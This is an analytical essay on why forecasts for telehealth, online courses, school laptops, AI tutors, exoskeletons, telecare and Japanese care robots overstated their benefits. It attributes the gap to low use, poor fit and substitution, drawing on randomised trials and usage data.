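Before 2020, Medicare paid for telehealth mainly in rural areas and usually required patients to call from a clinic. During the COVID-19 pandemic it began paying for calls from home nationwide, and Congress has since extended those rules through 2027. Many patients kept using the service after clinics reopened. Community health centres, which treat many rural and low-income patients, provided 18 million telehealth visits in 2023, about 13% of their total, according to the American Medical Association's *The case for permanent telehealth policy and expanded access to virtual care*.

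The pandemic makes added use harder to measure. Many people avoided clinics in 2020, so a call often replaced a visit they would have made in a normal year but not in that one. The Alliance for Connected Care, an industry group, commissioned an analysis of Medicare claims from 2019 to 2021 and presented it as correcting the "misconception" that telehealth is especially prone to overuse. Two of those three years were pandemic years, which are a poor guide to what patients do when clinics are open and feel safe to visit.

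A later industry analysis covers 1.67 million Medicare patients of several large health systems. HealthcareNOW Radio's *Nine Health Systems Show Telehealth Replaces, Not Adds, Medicare Visits* (2025) reports that these patients averaged 0.25 additional visits a year, which the American Telemedicine Association regards as essentially flat. Whether that increase is large depends on how many telehealth visits each patient made. Assuming telehealth caused all the extra visits, three quarters of telehealth visits replaced in-person ones if patients averaged one telehealth visit a year, but only half did if they averaged 0.5.

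Even if three quarters of telehealth visits replaced office visits, Medicare would not save money on visits alone. In Yamamoto's forecast, Medicare paid $83 for a telehealth visit, the same as for an office visit, in line with its policy at the time. When the two prices are equal, spending on visits breaks even only if every telehealth visit replaces an office visit, and any added use increases spending unless other calls replace urgent or emergency care. The increase would be small, because 0.25 extra visits at $83 each cost about $21 per patient a year.

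### When added use is worth paying for

Telehealth's defenders reply that added use is often the point of the service, since people who have no doctor nearby or can't take a morning off work may have gone without care they needed. Ashwood partly agreed, telling Health Data Management that giving people access to care, "by itself—isn't bad". To save money as well, Ashwood suggested charging patients more or offering the service mainly to people who often use emergency departments.

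The added calls don't have to do much good to justify their cost. At the prices in the Californian study, and with 12% of calls replacing an office visit, 100 calls cost $7,900 and replace $1,752 worth of visits. The net cost is therefore about $70 for each of the 88 added calls. If a QALY is worth $100,000, an added call is worth its cost when it produces the equivalent of six hours of full health. Treating a bladder infection a day earlier could easily do that. Advice about a cold that would have gone away anyway probably couldn't, and an unnecessary antibiotic could do harm. About 60% of the calls in Yamamoto's data ended with a prescription.

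Insurance claims can't show which kind of call is more common, because people who are ill and see nobody leave no record. The best test would be a trial that offers telehealth to some people at random and follows everyone in both groups, including those who never call. Researchers would have to measure health as well as visits, and run the trial long enough to detect any fall in emergency care. They should also report results separately for people who had no regular doctor at the start, since those people have the most to gain.

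Those people may also be harder to reach. In the most rural areas, 57% of Medicare patients said in a survey that their usual provider offers telehealth, compared with 69% in cities, according to the American Medical Association. The question was about a patient's usual provider, and people who go without care may not have one.

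## Whether people keep using it, and the case of online courses and teaching software

Promoters of online teaching hoped to reach people with no good school or university, as promoters of telemedicine hoped to reach people with no doctor nearby. A single call can settle a medical problem, but the benefit of a course depends on weeks or months of use, and many people who get access never put in that time. An estimate that applies a committed student's gain to everyone with access can be many times too high.

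### Predictions for universities, schools and laptops

In 2011 the Stanford professor Sebastian Thrun and a colleague put a computer science course online for free. About 200,000 people took it, according to Ladner's *The Way of the Future* (2012), and Thrun founded a company, Udacity, to offer more. Such courses became known as massive open online courses, or MOOCs. Ladner quotes a Wired magazine article that paraphrased Thrun as expecting that in ten years "job applicants will tout their Udacity degrees" and that in fifty years "there will be only 10 institutions in the world delivering higher education", of which Udacity might be one.

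Others expected the change sooner. In a 2012 survey by Elon University, some experts thought online courses would replace campus teaching at many institutions by 2020. The essay *The End of the University as We Know It* (2013) predicted "an all-out war of survival" among all universities below the very top.

The best-known forecast for American schools comes from *Disrupting Class*, a 2008 book by the Harvard business professor Clayton Christensen with Michael Horn and Curtis Johnson. They wrote that by 2019 "about 50 percent of high school courses will be delivered online" (quoted in Reilly, 2017, *Is K-12 public education being disrupted?*). They also expected the cost of an online course to fall by two thirds within ten years, and teachers to have more time to help pupils individually.

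One Laptop per Child, a charity that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wanted to give every child in poor countries a cheap, sturdy computer. MIT News (2005) gave a starting price of about $100, which would steadily fall. The founder, Nicholas Negroponte, planned to produce 100 to 150 million laptops by 2007, according to *The $100 laptop moves closer to reality*. The whole world then made just under 50 million a year. By July 2006, the target date had moved to 2008, according to Borja (2006) in *MIT Professor Touts $100 Laptops at Educational Technology Conference*.

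Negroponte called the project a "slam-dunk" but published no figure for how much children would learn. When the World Bank asked whether the project had done any studies, he said it hadn't and that "there is no time for pilots", according to Computerwoche.

### Who finished the free university courses

Harvard and MIT offered their free courses through edX, their joint venture, and gave researchers the records. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analysed 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people between 2012 and May 2018. More than half of those who registered for a course never opened it. Of those who opened one in 2017–18, 3.1% finished with a passing grade, down from 5.0% in 2013–14.

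Most learners did not take another course the year after they first registered. The share who did fell from 38% of the 2012–13 group to 12% of the 2015–16 group, which was the largest. The number of new learners also fell, from 1.1 million in 2015–16 to about 500,000 two years later.

A low completion rate does not by itself mean that a course failed. Registering was free, so many people presumably signed up out of curiosity, and some may have learned what they wanted from a few lectures. But only 15% of people who said in a survey that they intended to finish did so in 2017–18. Among those who had paid for a certificate, 46% finished.

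The courses also did little for people with few other options. In 2017–18, the group of countries ranked lowest on the United Nations' Human Development Index accounted for 3.2% of registrations and 1.4% of certificates. Its number of certificates had fallen to 298, from 796 in the first year. The highest-ranked group received 69% of certificates. Its share of registrations fell from 66% in 2013–14 to 56%, so the audience became somewhat more international, but the people who earned certificates did not.

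By November 2013, Thrun had come to a similar view of his own courses, telling Fast Company, "We have a lousy product." The ten-year part of the prediction attributed to him failed, since Udacity moved into job training and its certificates never replaced ordinary degrees. The fifty-year part runs until 2062, but the number of universities isn't yet heading towards ten. US federal data for autumn 2024 cover more than 5,600 institutions.

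### How low use shrinks the average gain

Researchers usually report effects on learning in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' scores are spread. A student in the middle of the group who gained 0.1 standard deviations would score higher than about 54% of the group.

If a share u of the people with access use a product enough to benefit, and the others gain nothing, then

average gain per person with access = u × gain among those who use it enough

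Suppose that finishing an edX course raises a student's score in the subject by 0.5 standard deviations, which would be a large effect. The completion figures for 2017–18 then give these averages:

| Group | Share who finished | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for a certificate | 46% | 0.23 |
| Said they intended to finish | 15% | 0.08 |
| Opened the course | 3.1% | 0.016 |
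| Registered | 1.8% | 0.009 |

The course is equally good in every row. Multiplying the full 0.5 by the number of registrations would give an estimate about 56 times too high. The table somewhat understates the benefit, because people who leave halfway have usually learned something. If those who opened the course but didn't finish gained 0.02 on average, the figure for everyone who opened it would more than double, to 0.035, which is still small.

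School software has the same problem, even though teachers can tell pupils to use it. In *The 5 Percent Problem*, Holt (2024) looked at studies of several popular maths programs and found that only about 5% of pupils had used them as much as the makers recommended. If those pupils gain 0.3 standard deviations and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across the school is 0.015 standard deviations.

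The advertised figure of 0.3 may itself be too high if it comes from comparing keen users with everyone else. Pupils who do their maths practice every week are probably more motivated or have more help at home, and would have improved faster than other pupils even without the software. If half of their apparent gain comes from these advantages, the average benefit falls to 0.0075, one fortieth of the advertised figure.

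A randomised trial avoids both errors if the researchers use an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone offered the product, including those who never open it, with everyone not offered it. The result already reflects how much people used the product in the trial, so researchers can multiply it by the number of people who will get access, provided those people use the product about as much. People often use a product less when it spreads beyond a trial, because a trial usually has staff who remind teachers to use it and fix whatever breaks.

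A small average benefit can still justify the cost when an extra user costs almost nothing. Harvard and MIT's online courses produced 30,650 completions in 2017–18, and the million or so people who opened a course and left cost them very little. A small average benefit is less likely to justify buying a laptop for every child, because the buyer pays the full price whether or not the child learns anything.

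### The share of school courses online

Christensen and his co-authors based their date of 2019 on a substitution curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how a new product displaces an old one. The method assumes that the ratio of new to old grows by the same percentage every year. In 2007 about 1% of courses were online, a ratio of 1 to 99. To reach 1 to 1 by 2019, the ratio had to grow by 47% a year. At that rate, the online share would reach 9% in 2013, close to the 10% in the Christensen Institute's (2008) press release. Enrolments had grown 22-fold since 2000, or about 56% a year, so 47% may have looked cautious.

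Growth then slowed sharply. The share of public school pupils in schools that teach entirely online rose from 0.4% in 2013–14 to 0.6% in 2019–20, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Identifying Virtual Schools Using the Common Core of Data (CCD)* (2021). The share grew by less than 7% a year.

Many more pupils take one or two online courses while attending an ordinary school than study online full-time. The Digital Learning Collaborative's *Snapshot 2019* (2019) counted about 310,000 full-time online pupils and almost a million enrolments in single courses from state-supported virtual schools. If all the full-time online pupils were in high school and took six courses each, the two groups together accounted for about 3% of the courses taken by America's 15 million secondary pupils.

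This leaves out online courses that school districts run themselves. Almost nobody counts these, but Michigan does. Michigan Virtual reported 639,130 enrolments in virtual courses in 2018–19, 79% of them by pupils in the four high school years. Michigan has about 1.47 million pupils. If they are spread evenly across the school years and take six courses each, between 9% and 19% of high school courses were virtual, depending on whether an enrolment lasts half a year or a full one. Michigan also has an unusually large share of full-time online pupils, so the national figure was probably lower. The forecast of 50% was therefore far too high, though by less than the national counts suggest.

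Defenders of the forecast have read it more loosely. By 2013 its authors still stood by the 50% but expected most of the online teaching to take place in ordinary classrooms, according to Education Next's *While K–12 Schools Resist, Digital Learning Disrupts Higher Education*. In *Has online learning really disrupted K–12 education in the US?*, written for the institute that Christensen co-founded, Arnett (2020) concedes that nobody collected the data to check the forecast, but suggests it was "on target" because 65% of teachers said in a survey that they used digital tools every day.

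McKinsey's forecast for autonomous vehicles also looks better if it includes cars that need a driver, and the same objection applies here. The book expected the benefits to come from letting pupils learn at their own pace, which they can't do when a teacher shows the whole class a video. Arnett acknowledges this, citing a survey in which 60% of educators rarely or never used adaptive software (programs that adjust to each pupil) to let pupils set their own pace.

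*Disrupting Class* correctly predicted that online courses would take hold first where the alternative was no course at all, such as in a small rural school with no one to teach advanced calculus. In figures that Reilly cites from 2015, 47% of high school pupils who studied online did so to take a course their school didn't offer. Watson (2019), in *Disrupting Class got the numbers wrong but the theory right*, argues that the book's prediction that these courses would improve until they displaced ordinary lessons was mistaken. Reilly adds that the book's curve was based on private companies, whose customers can switch supplier, whereas a school district answers to voters, legislators and parents.

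Pupils don't always succeed in online courses even when a grade depends on it. In Michigan, they passed 65% of the virtual courses they took at schools with a general curriculum, and 42% at alternative schools, which mostly serve pupils who have struggled elsewhere.

### Laptops in Peru

By early 2012, One Laptop per Child had distributed just over two million laptops in 36 countries, about 2% of the 100 million it had hoped to ship in 2008 alone. Governments paid about $200 for each, twice the promised price. Peru bought the most, 902,000. At that price, a laptop cost nearly half of what Peru spent per primary pupil each year.

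*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) reports the first large randomised trial of giving every pupil a laptop, which covered 319 poor rural schools. After about 15 months, the schools randomly chosen to receive laptops had 1.18 computers per pupil, compared with 0.12 in the other schools. Their average scores in maths and language were 0.003 standard deviations higher. The 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.11, so the trial could have missed a small gain but not a large one.

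Low use explains only part of this. In the week before the survey, 82% of pupils with laptops had used a computer at school, compared with 26% in the other schools. Use at home was lower, at 42%, partly because some head teachers and parents feared that nobody would replace a broken or stolen machine. But pupils mostly used the laptops for activities that had little to do with maths or language. The logs showed a lot of word processing, games, music and recording. The government had loaded 39 programs and about 200 books, but no software linked directly to the two subjects, and teachers had no clear instructions on which programs suited which lesson. Each use therefore brought almost no gain in the subjects the schools tested.

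The trial found higher scores on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations, about five months of normal development, but chance could plausibly explain it.

Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, tested whether 15 months had been too short for benefits to appear by following pupils in 531 other Peruvian schools for up to ten years. They found no significant effect on school results, on the share of pupils who finished primary or secondary school, or on university entry. Fewer pupils may have moved up a class on time. Pupils became better at using computers, but the earlier gain in general cognitive skills did not appear again.

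*Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail about what happened in class. By 2013 teachers in the laptop schools used computers for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the comparison schools, who already used them for 3.7 hours. Teachers with laptops had received more training but were no better at using computers.

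This second trial rules out an average gain above 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading. The comparison schools also received some laptops from 2011 onwards, eventually 0.4 per pupil, which would make any benefit look smaller. Even assuming they had that many from the start, the upper limit for maths would rise only to about 0.08.

Computers may help schools more under other conditions. Cueto and colleagues cite a study of Peruvian schools in which scores rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations one year after schools gained internet access, and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. The schools did not get access at random, so something else may have helped them. Trials of particular learning programs have also had better results than trials of laptops alone, especially where pupils used the programs in extra lessons after school.

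### Cheap degrees and new students

Online teaching has had its clearest success with degrees that cost much less than the campus version. In 2013 Udacity formed a partnership with the Georgia Institute of Technology, which soon offered an online master's degree in computer science for about $7,000, less than a fifth of the campus price. Students had to qualify for admission, pay, and pass exams for a degree that employers already recognised. These conditions exclude most casual users, so enrolment measures reach much better here than it does for a free course.

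Goodman, Melkers and Pallais (2019), in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?*, tested whether Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science drew new students or took them from other universities. In the early admission rounds, the university mainly accepted applicants whose earlier grades were above a cut-off they didn't know about. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off were otherwise very similar, but those just above it were far more likely to be studying for a degree later, because most of those just below it had not enrolled anywhere else. The researchers estimated that the programme alone would increase the number of Americans earning master's degrees in computer science each year by about 7%.

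The whole purpose of Georgia Tech's online teaching was to enroll additional students, whereas additional use costs a health insurer money. But most of the new students were mid-career workers who already had a first degree, not the people with little access to education whom the MOOC companies had hoped to reach.

Ordinary universities also took up online teaching on a large scale. Palmer (2026) reports in *Post-Pandemic, Online Ed Has 'Staying Power'* that nearly 54% of American college students took at least some of their courses at a distance in autumn 2024, compared with 36% in 2019. The pandemic forced much of that growth, and the existing universities kept their students.

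### AI tutors

An AI tutor is a chatbot that explains a subject and answers a student's questions. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of the free lesson site Khan Academy, told a TED conference that AI was close to bringing "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" by giving every student a personal tutor. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that children would have virtual tutors for any subject, in any language and at any pace. Neither gave a date or a number, so these are claims about potential benefit.

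Khan cited a 1984 finding by the psychologist Benjamin Bloom that tutored students scored two standard deviations higher than students in ordinary classes. That would put the average tutored student ahead of 98% of the others. Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan (2020) later combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average gain of only 0.37 standard deviations. An AI tutor could therefore match a typical human tutor and still produce less than a fifth of the gain Bloom reported.

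The largest effects of AI tutors come from short experiments with motivated students. Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a purpose-built AI tutor and another in a well-taught class, in random order. Students learned 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations more with the tutor, and typically spent 49 minutes on a lesson that took an hour in class. But the researchers tested them right after each lesson, only on that lesson's material, and a student can gain a standard deviation on one topic without a noticeable change in a year's results.

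De Simone and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial in Nigeria, where secondary pupils used a chatbot in twelve 90-minute after-school sessions with teachers in the room. English scores rose by an average of 0.23 standard deviations among all pupils offered a place, which is impressive for at most 18 hours. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain must come from additional teaching time, as it probably did in the successful after-school programs before AI. If a ministry handed out accounts without the sessions, and 5% of pupils put in the same hours by themselves, the average gain would be about 0.01 standard deviations.

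More use doesn't always mean more learning. Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand Turkish high school pupils to practise maths with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Over four 90-minute sessions, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with only books and notes, and pupils with the hints did 127% better. When all the pupils then took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% worse than the books-and-notes group, and those who had used the hints scored about the same as that group. A company that measured its product by practice scores would have reported a large benefit in both cases.

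AI can also help the human tutor. In a trial with 900 tutors and 1,800 American pupils, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave half of the tutors live suggestions from a language model. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had poor ratings before the trial. The pupils didn't have to choose to use the AI, because they were already in a tutoring session.

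Trials as good as these are a small part of the research. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, November 2026) reports that a Stanford University group reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when the AI explained things or set practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The group's March 2026 review had found 20 such studies, according to AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026). Five of the new studies tested tools for pupils in American schools, which none of the earlier ones had done.

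The earlier review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), found clear improvements while students were using AI and mixed results once they worked without it. Much of the research it covered involved adults or experiments as short as 20 minutes. Such studies provide very little evidence about whether a 14-year-old will still be using an AI tutor months later.

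Pooling studies of AI in education hasn't produced reliable results so far. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, describes an audit of 39 papers that each combine the results of many studies. All of them reported benefits, but the audit found them unreliable, with serious flaws that journal reviewers had missed. Their agreement is also suspicious, because careful trials have had mixed results.

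The evidence is more encouraging for teachers. Fesler and colleagues found that teachers who planned lessons with AI spent less time planning, and the lessons were no worse. This benefit doesn't depend on pupils' persistence, and saving time gives teachers a good reason to keep using the tool. However, pupils who learn that their teacher used AI may become less motivated, according to Meltzer (2026) in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*.

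## Whether devices suit and reach their users, and the case of assistive technology and care robots

Assistive technology is equipment, from hearing aids to robotic legs, that helps disabled or older people do things they would otherwise find hard or impossible. People who need it have more reason to persist than most people who sign up for a free online course. But their bodies, homes and illnesses differ so much that a device that suits one person may be useless to another with the same diagnosis. Forecasters who counted everyone with an impairment as a possible user therefore tended to overestimate scope, the term that proved most accurate for surgical robots.

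### Robotic limbs and exoskeletons

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that straps to the body and moves the legs, so that a paralysed person can stand and walk, usually with crutches. In 2013 the McKinsey Global Institute estimated what exoskeletons and robotic limbs could be worth in 2025:

1. About 50 million people have impaired mobility (N).
2. By 2025, 5 to 10% of them use a robotic limb or exoskeleton (r), which makes 2.5 to 5 million users.
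3. Each user gains a benefit worth $240,000 to $390,000 (g × v).
4. The low figures multiply to $0.6 trillion a year and the high figures to about $2 trillion.

The third step looks too high for a single year. At $100,000 per QALY, $240,000 equals 2.4 years of full health, and a person can gain at most one in a year. Unless McKinsey valued a year of health much more highly, the figure must cover benefits spread over several years. The total would then recur only if another 2.5 to 5 million people got a device every year. If the benefits are spread over ten years of use, the same assumptions give $60 billion to $195 billion a year.

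Actual sales have been far smaller. Lifeward makes the ReWalk, which in 2014 became the first exoskeleton that US regulators cleared for use at home. The company's total revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $3.9 million, according to its *Oramed strategic transaction successfully closed and $10 million financing received* (2026). Medicare pays a little over $90,000 for one device. Even if all the revenue had come from exoskeletons at that price, Lifeward would have sold about 43 in the quarter, a rate of about 170 a year. At that rate, a hundred such companies would need more than a century to supply 2.5 million people.

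Robotic limbs are more common. Amputees have worn computer-controlled knees since the 1990s, but the total number of wearers is hard to establish. A total of 250,000 would be a tenth of McKinsey's low figure and would include some people who already had such a knee in 2013.

Lifeward reports that Aetna, Humana and UnitedHealthcare now cover the ReWalk exoskeleton in their Medicare Advantage plans, which insure about 16 million people. Few of those people could use one. The National Spinal Cord Injury Statistical Center estimates that roughly 300,000 Americans live with a spinal cord injury, and at that rate the three insurers' plans would include about 14,000 people with such an injury. Some of them could not use the device because their arms are too weak for crutches or their bones are too fragile to bear their weight. Most people with impaired mobility have other conditions, such as arthritis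 or the effects of a stroke, that an exoskeleton for paralysed legs does not help.

The best trial found little benefit even among suitable users. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, researchers randomly assigned 161 veterans to use either a wheelchair alone or a wheelchair and an exoskeleton for four months. The two groups' ratings of their mental and physical health did not differ significantly. Those given the exoskeleton used it for only 86 minutes a week, according to 2 Minute Medicine (2024). At that rate, a $90,000 device that lasts five years would cost about $240 per hour of use.

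The main reason for not using the exoskeleton was that no companion was available (43.9%). Illness accounted for 17.4% and being busy for 14.4%. The veterans needed someone with them in case they fell, so a device meant to make them more independent depended on another person's free time. They used it too little for the trial to show the effects of walking in an exoskeleton every day. A model that balanced by itself might get much more use.

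Smaller studies had similar results. In *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury*, van Dijsseldonk, van Nes and colleagues (2020) report lending a ReWalk to 14 people, who used it on a median of 9 days out of 16. One person used it on one day and another on 15. The review *Knowledge Gaps in Biophysical Changes After Powered Robotic Exoskeleton Walking* describes a study of ten users whose quality of life improved slightly, although the device fell short of their expectations. Another study in the review found greater satisfaction with life only among people with long-standing injuries, and a third found no significant change.

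Walking may also matter less to users than outsiders assume. Anderson (2004), in *Targeting Recovery*, asked 681 people with spinal cord injuries which function they most wanted back. Those with all four limbs affected most often chose the use of their arms and hands, and those with only their legs affected most often chose sexual function.

### Alarms and sensors to keep people out of care homes

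Telecare uses alarms and sensors in the home to detect accidents and unusual behaviour, such as a fall or gas left on, and call for help. Telehealth, by contrast, tracks an illness. The Department of Health's *Building Telecare in England* (2005) cited research suggesting that, with telecare, up to 35% of the 500,000 older people in care homes, or 175,000 people, could live at home or in housing with care staff on hand. The department gave councils £80 million over two years to reach at least 160,000 more older people, or £500 per person.

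In February 2010 the Department of Health estimated that telecare could prevent 160,000 people a year from entering residential care and save £2.0 billion. Its example was North Yorkshire, where the council reported saving over £1 million in a year, an average of £3,600 per person, which implies fewer than 300 people.

Scotland had apparently confirmed such estimates. Digital Health's *Telecare delivers savings in Scotland* reports that the country's programme saved £11.15 million in 2007–08 among 7,902 users. By 2010 it had avoided more than 2,650 care-home admissions, about 88% of the 3,025 expected, according to Telecare Aware's *New evidence to support telecare business cases*. But someone has to judge which users would otherwise have gone into a home, and staff who have just installed the equipment are likely to overestimate the number. A later Scottish Government review found a positive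 return in all ten economic studies it covered, and said they probably understated the value.

England's Whole System Demonstrator also tested telecare on a separate group of 2,600 people, using the same design as its telehealth trial. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2013) reports that telecare users got a base unit, a pendant alarm and an average of 4.2 other devices. After 12 months, 3.1% of them had moved permanently into a care home, compared with 3.2% of the control group. Slightly fewer telecare users had gone into hospital (46.8% against 49.2%), but the difference was statistically significant under only one of the two adjustment methods. Spending on hospital care and social care did not differ significantly.

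The interval for care homes runs from 43% lower odds to 59% higher, so the trial could have missed a large effect in percentage terms. It is more useful for checking the national estimate. The Department of Health counted about 1.25 million adults with council-funded care. If 3.2% of them entered a care home each year, that would be 40,000 people, so telecare couldn't have prevented 160,000 entries even by keeping all of them at home. The true number of entries was probably higher, because recruiters may have passed over people at high risk and the trial left out residents who paid the full cost themselves. Even so, preventing 160,000 entries a year would have required both a much higher rate of entry and a very effective device.

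Henderson, Knapp and colleagues (2014) put the cost of telecare at £297,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) in *Cost-effectiveness of telecare for people with social care needs*. Cheaper equipment and support reduced this to £161,000, still more than five times what the health service normally accepts.

### The ATTILA trial in dementia

People with dementia seemed more likely to benefit, since many of them enter care homes and alarms address some of the reasons they do. In the ATTILA trial, reported in *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living*, Howard, Gathercole and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 495 people in 11 English council areas to two groups. Everyone had their needs assessed. One group could then get any device the assessor recommended, such as medication reminders or door sensors, while the other could get only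 smoke and carbon monoxide detectors and a pendant alarm.

Over the trial, 200 people moved into care. People who had the full package entered care at a rate 25% lower than those who didn't, but by chance they had also started the trial better able to wash, dress and feed themselves. After adjustment for this, the rate was 16% lower, with an interval from 37% lower to 12% higher. The full package may therefore delay the move into care by a useful amount, but the trial doesn't demonstrate that it does.

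The reasons people moved may help explain why the total changed so little. Fewer people in the full-package group moved because they could no longer manage daily tasks (14 against 29) or because they wandered (5 against 13). More moved because of worries about safety (12 against 4), which the devices were supposed to relieve. Howard and colleagues suggest that the alarms may have made families more aware of danger, but the numbers are too small to be sure.

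People with the full package also rated their own health lower. Over two years they had 0.105 fewer QALYs, equivalent to about 38 days of full health. Many of these ratings were missing, and ratings by their carers showed no difference, so the lower ratings do not establish that the devices did harm. Some people with dementia and their carers found the equipment disruptive.

Both trials compared a fuller package with care that could include a pendant alarm, so neither shows that alarms are useless. The basic alarm may provide most of the benefit. In ATTILA, the full package cost only £108 more per person over the whole trial (£322 against £214). The devices that councils installed also often failed to match the needs assessors had found.

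*Using telecare to support the independence of older people* (Woolham and Steils, 2022) describes how that mismatch arises. The 2005 grant came with performance indicators that pushed councils to install equipment very quickly in as many homes as possible. In a later survey of English councils, which had a 75% response rate, some reported that they did not always complete a formal assessment or visit the person's home. Assessors chose from what the council had in stock, mostly pendant alarms and fall detectors. Nearly half of the councils said that a relative was the first to respond to an alarm. Woolham, who also worked on ATTILA, thinks that poor matching may explain the trial results. That is plausible, but an advance estimate for England has to be based on the assessments that English councils will actually carry out.

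The trials did little to change the views of some of the people who buy telecare. One manager told the researchers that the Demonstrator's findings did "not tally" with what customers said, and another called its sample limited, although no earlier randomised trial of telecare had been nearly as large. Tunstall, which made the base units for the Demonstrator, has promoted very different numbers. Research it commissioned credits telecare with 8.6 more months of independence at home, whereas Howard's team had designed ATTILA to detect an average gain of 55 days.

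Newer systems combine data from several sensors and look for gradual changes, such as fewer trips to the kitchen. A review by the University of Oxford and RAND found that this approach had gained momentum since the pandemic. The older trials don't show whether it works, because the equipment they tested mostly raised an alarm after something had gone wrong.

### Care robots in Japan

Japan has fewer young workers each year and more frail old people, and its government has promoted robots as part of the answer. In its 2015 Robot Strategy, the government aimed to raise the share of people who wanted to use robots in giving care from 60% to 80%, and to reduce back injuries among care workers. Neither target measured how much work robots would do. Reuters reported in 2018 that the economy ministry expected the domestic care robot industry to reach 400 billion yen, about $3.8 billion, by 2035.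 Worldwide sales of robots for care and disability were $19.2 million in 2016, so even if Japan had accounted for all of them, its sales would have to grow by about 32% a year for 19 years.

Robots spread quickly at first, helped by local subsidies that typically paid half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000) per robot. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) found that 17.6% of nursing homes in a national survey had at least one robot in 2016, and 26% of the 857 homes it analysed had one in 2017.

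| Type of robot | Share of nursing homes with one, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring (detects falls or people leaving bed) | 14.9% |
| Transfer (helps staff lift residents) | 7.7% |
| Mobility (helps residents walk, wash or use the toilet) | 5.3% |
| Communication (keeps residents company) | 2.8% |

Most of these robots were therefore more like English telecare than a machine that does a nurse's work. The figures also count a home with one device the same as a home with fifty, so they are a poor measure of the share of care that involved a robot.

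Well-run homes may both buy robots and attract staff, so Eggleston and colleagues estimated the effect of robots on staffing by using the number of robots that each prefecture planned to subsidise. Homes have no say in that plan, so if those in prefectures that planned to subsidise more robots have more staff, robots are a more likely cause than good management. They estimated that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and of nurses by 39%, with all of the increase in temporary or part-time staff. Managers of homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping workers.

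The direction of that result is more believable than its size. An average home had 42 care workers, so a 28% increase means hiring about 12 more, and it is hard to see how a few bed sensors would cause that. In a simple comparison, homes with robots had only 3 to 8% more staff than homes without them. Prefectures that planned more robots may also have helped their homes in other ways, although the researchers checked for several such differences and found none that mattered.

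Robots did not reduce the number of people a home employed. Most homes were already nearly full, so additional staff meant more workers per resident. That may be good for residents, but it doesn't necessarily ease a national shortage, because a home may hire its additional care workers from other homes. In 2025 the health ministry expected the shortage to reach 570,000 workers by 2040.

The evidence on care itself is fairly encouraging. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston followed homes over time and found that those with robots used fewer restraints and their residents had fewer pressure ulcers, which are sores caused by lying still too long. Staff spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact. But in a summary of the work, Lee and colleagues report more falls in homes with mobility robots, perhaps because frail residents tried to do more. Some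 of the gains may also come from better management rather than from the robots.

### Abandoned devices and the cost of support

Many users give up on devices that work as designed. *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Phillips and Zhao, 1993) surveyed 227 American adults with various disabilities, who had completely stopped using 29.3% of their devices. Abandonment was more likely when the supplier had not considered the user's opinion, when the device was easy to obtain, when it performed badly, and when the user's needs changed. *Upper Limb Prosthesis Use and Abandonment* (Biddiss and Chau, 2007) reviewed 25 years of studies and found average rejection rates for electric arms of 23% among adults and 35% among children. Adults rejected simpler cable-operated arms at almost the same rate, 26%.

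Some abandonment is harmless, since a person who recovers no longer needs a crutch. But if people stop using 29% of devices soon after delivery, the benefit falls by 29% and the cost per device in use rises by 41%.

The price of the device is often only part of the cost, because someone also has to assess the user, fit the device, teach its use, repair it and reassess the user as an illness progresses. A council can save money by skipping the assessment, but then more of the equipment will be wrong for the people who get it. Official estimates also easily miss the burden on relatives, such as the time they spend answering alarms or walking beside someone in an exoskeleton.

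Forecasters would have discovered many of these problems if they had asked users. A paralysed person could have told McKinsey that walking in a machine for an hour might require a helper and take up an afternoon. Asking would at least have distinguished the people who wanted a walking machine from everyone with impaired mobility. The forecasts would still have been imprecise, because people also misjudge what they will use, as the ten disappointed ReWalk users show.

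### Screen readers, captions and speech recognition

The greatest success in assistive technology has come largely from ordinary phones and computers. A screen reader is software that reads the text on a screen aloud for blind people. In the 2000s a leading one for Windows cost about $900 or more. Apple built one into the iPhone in 2009 at no extra charge, and Google did the same for Android. In surveys by WebAIM, an American accessibility organisation, the share of screen reader users who used one on a mobile device rose from 12% in January 2009 to about 91% in the winter of 2023–24. The respondents were volunteers already comfortable online, so the figure for all blind people is lower.

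Captions had spread in the same way on television. In the 1980s deaf Americans needed a separate decoder costing around $200 to see them. From July 1993 US law required a decoder in nearly every new set. Phones can now caption speech as it happens, and people who can't use a keyboard can dictate text and control the phone by voice.

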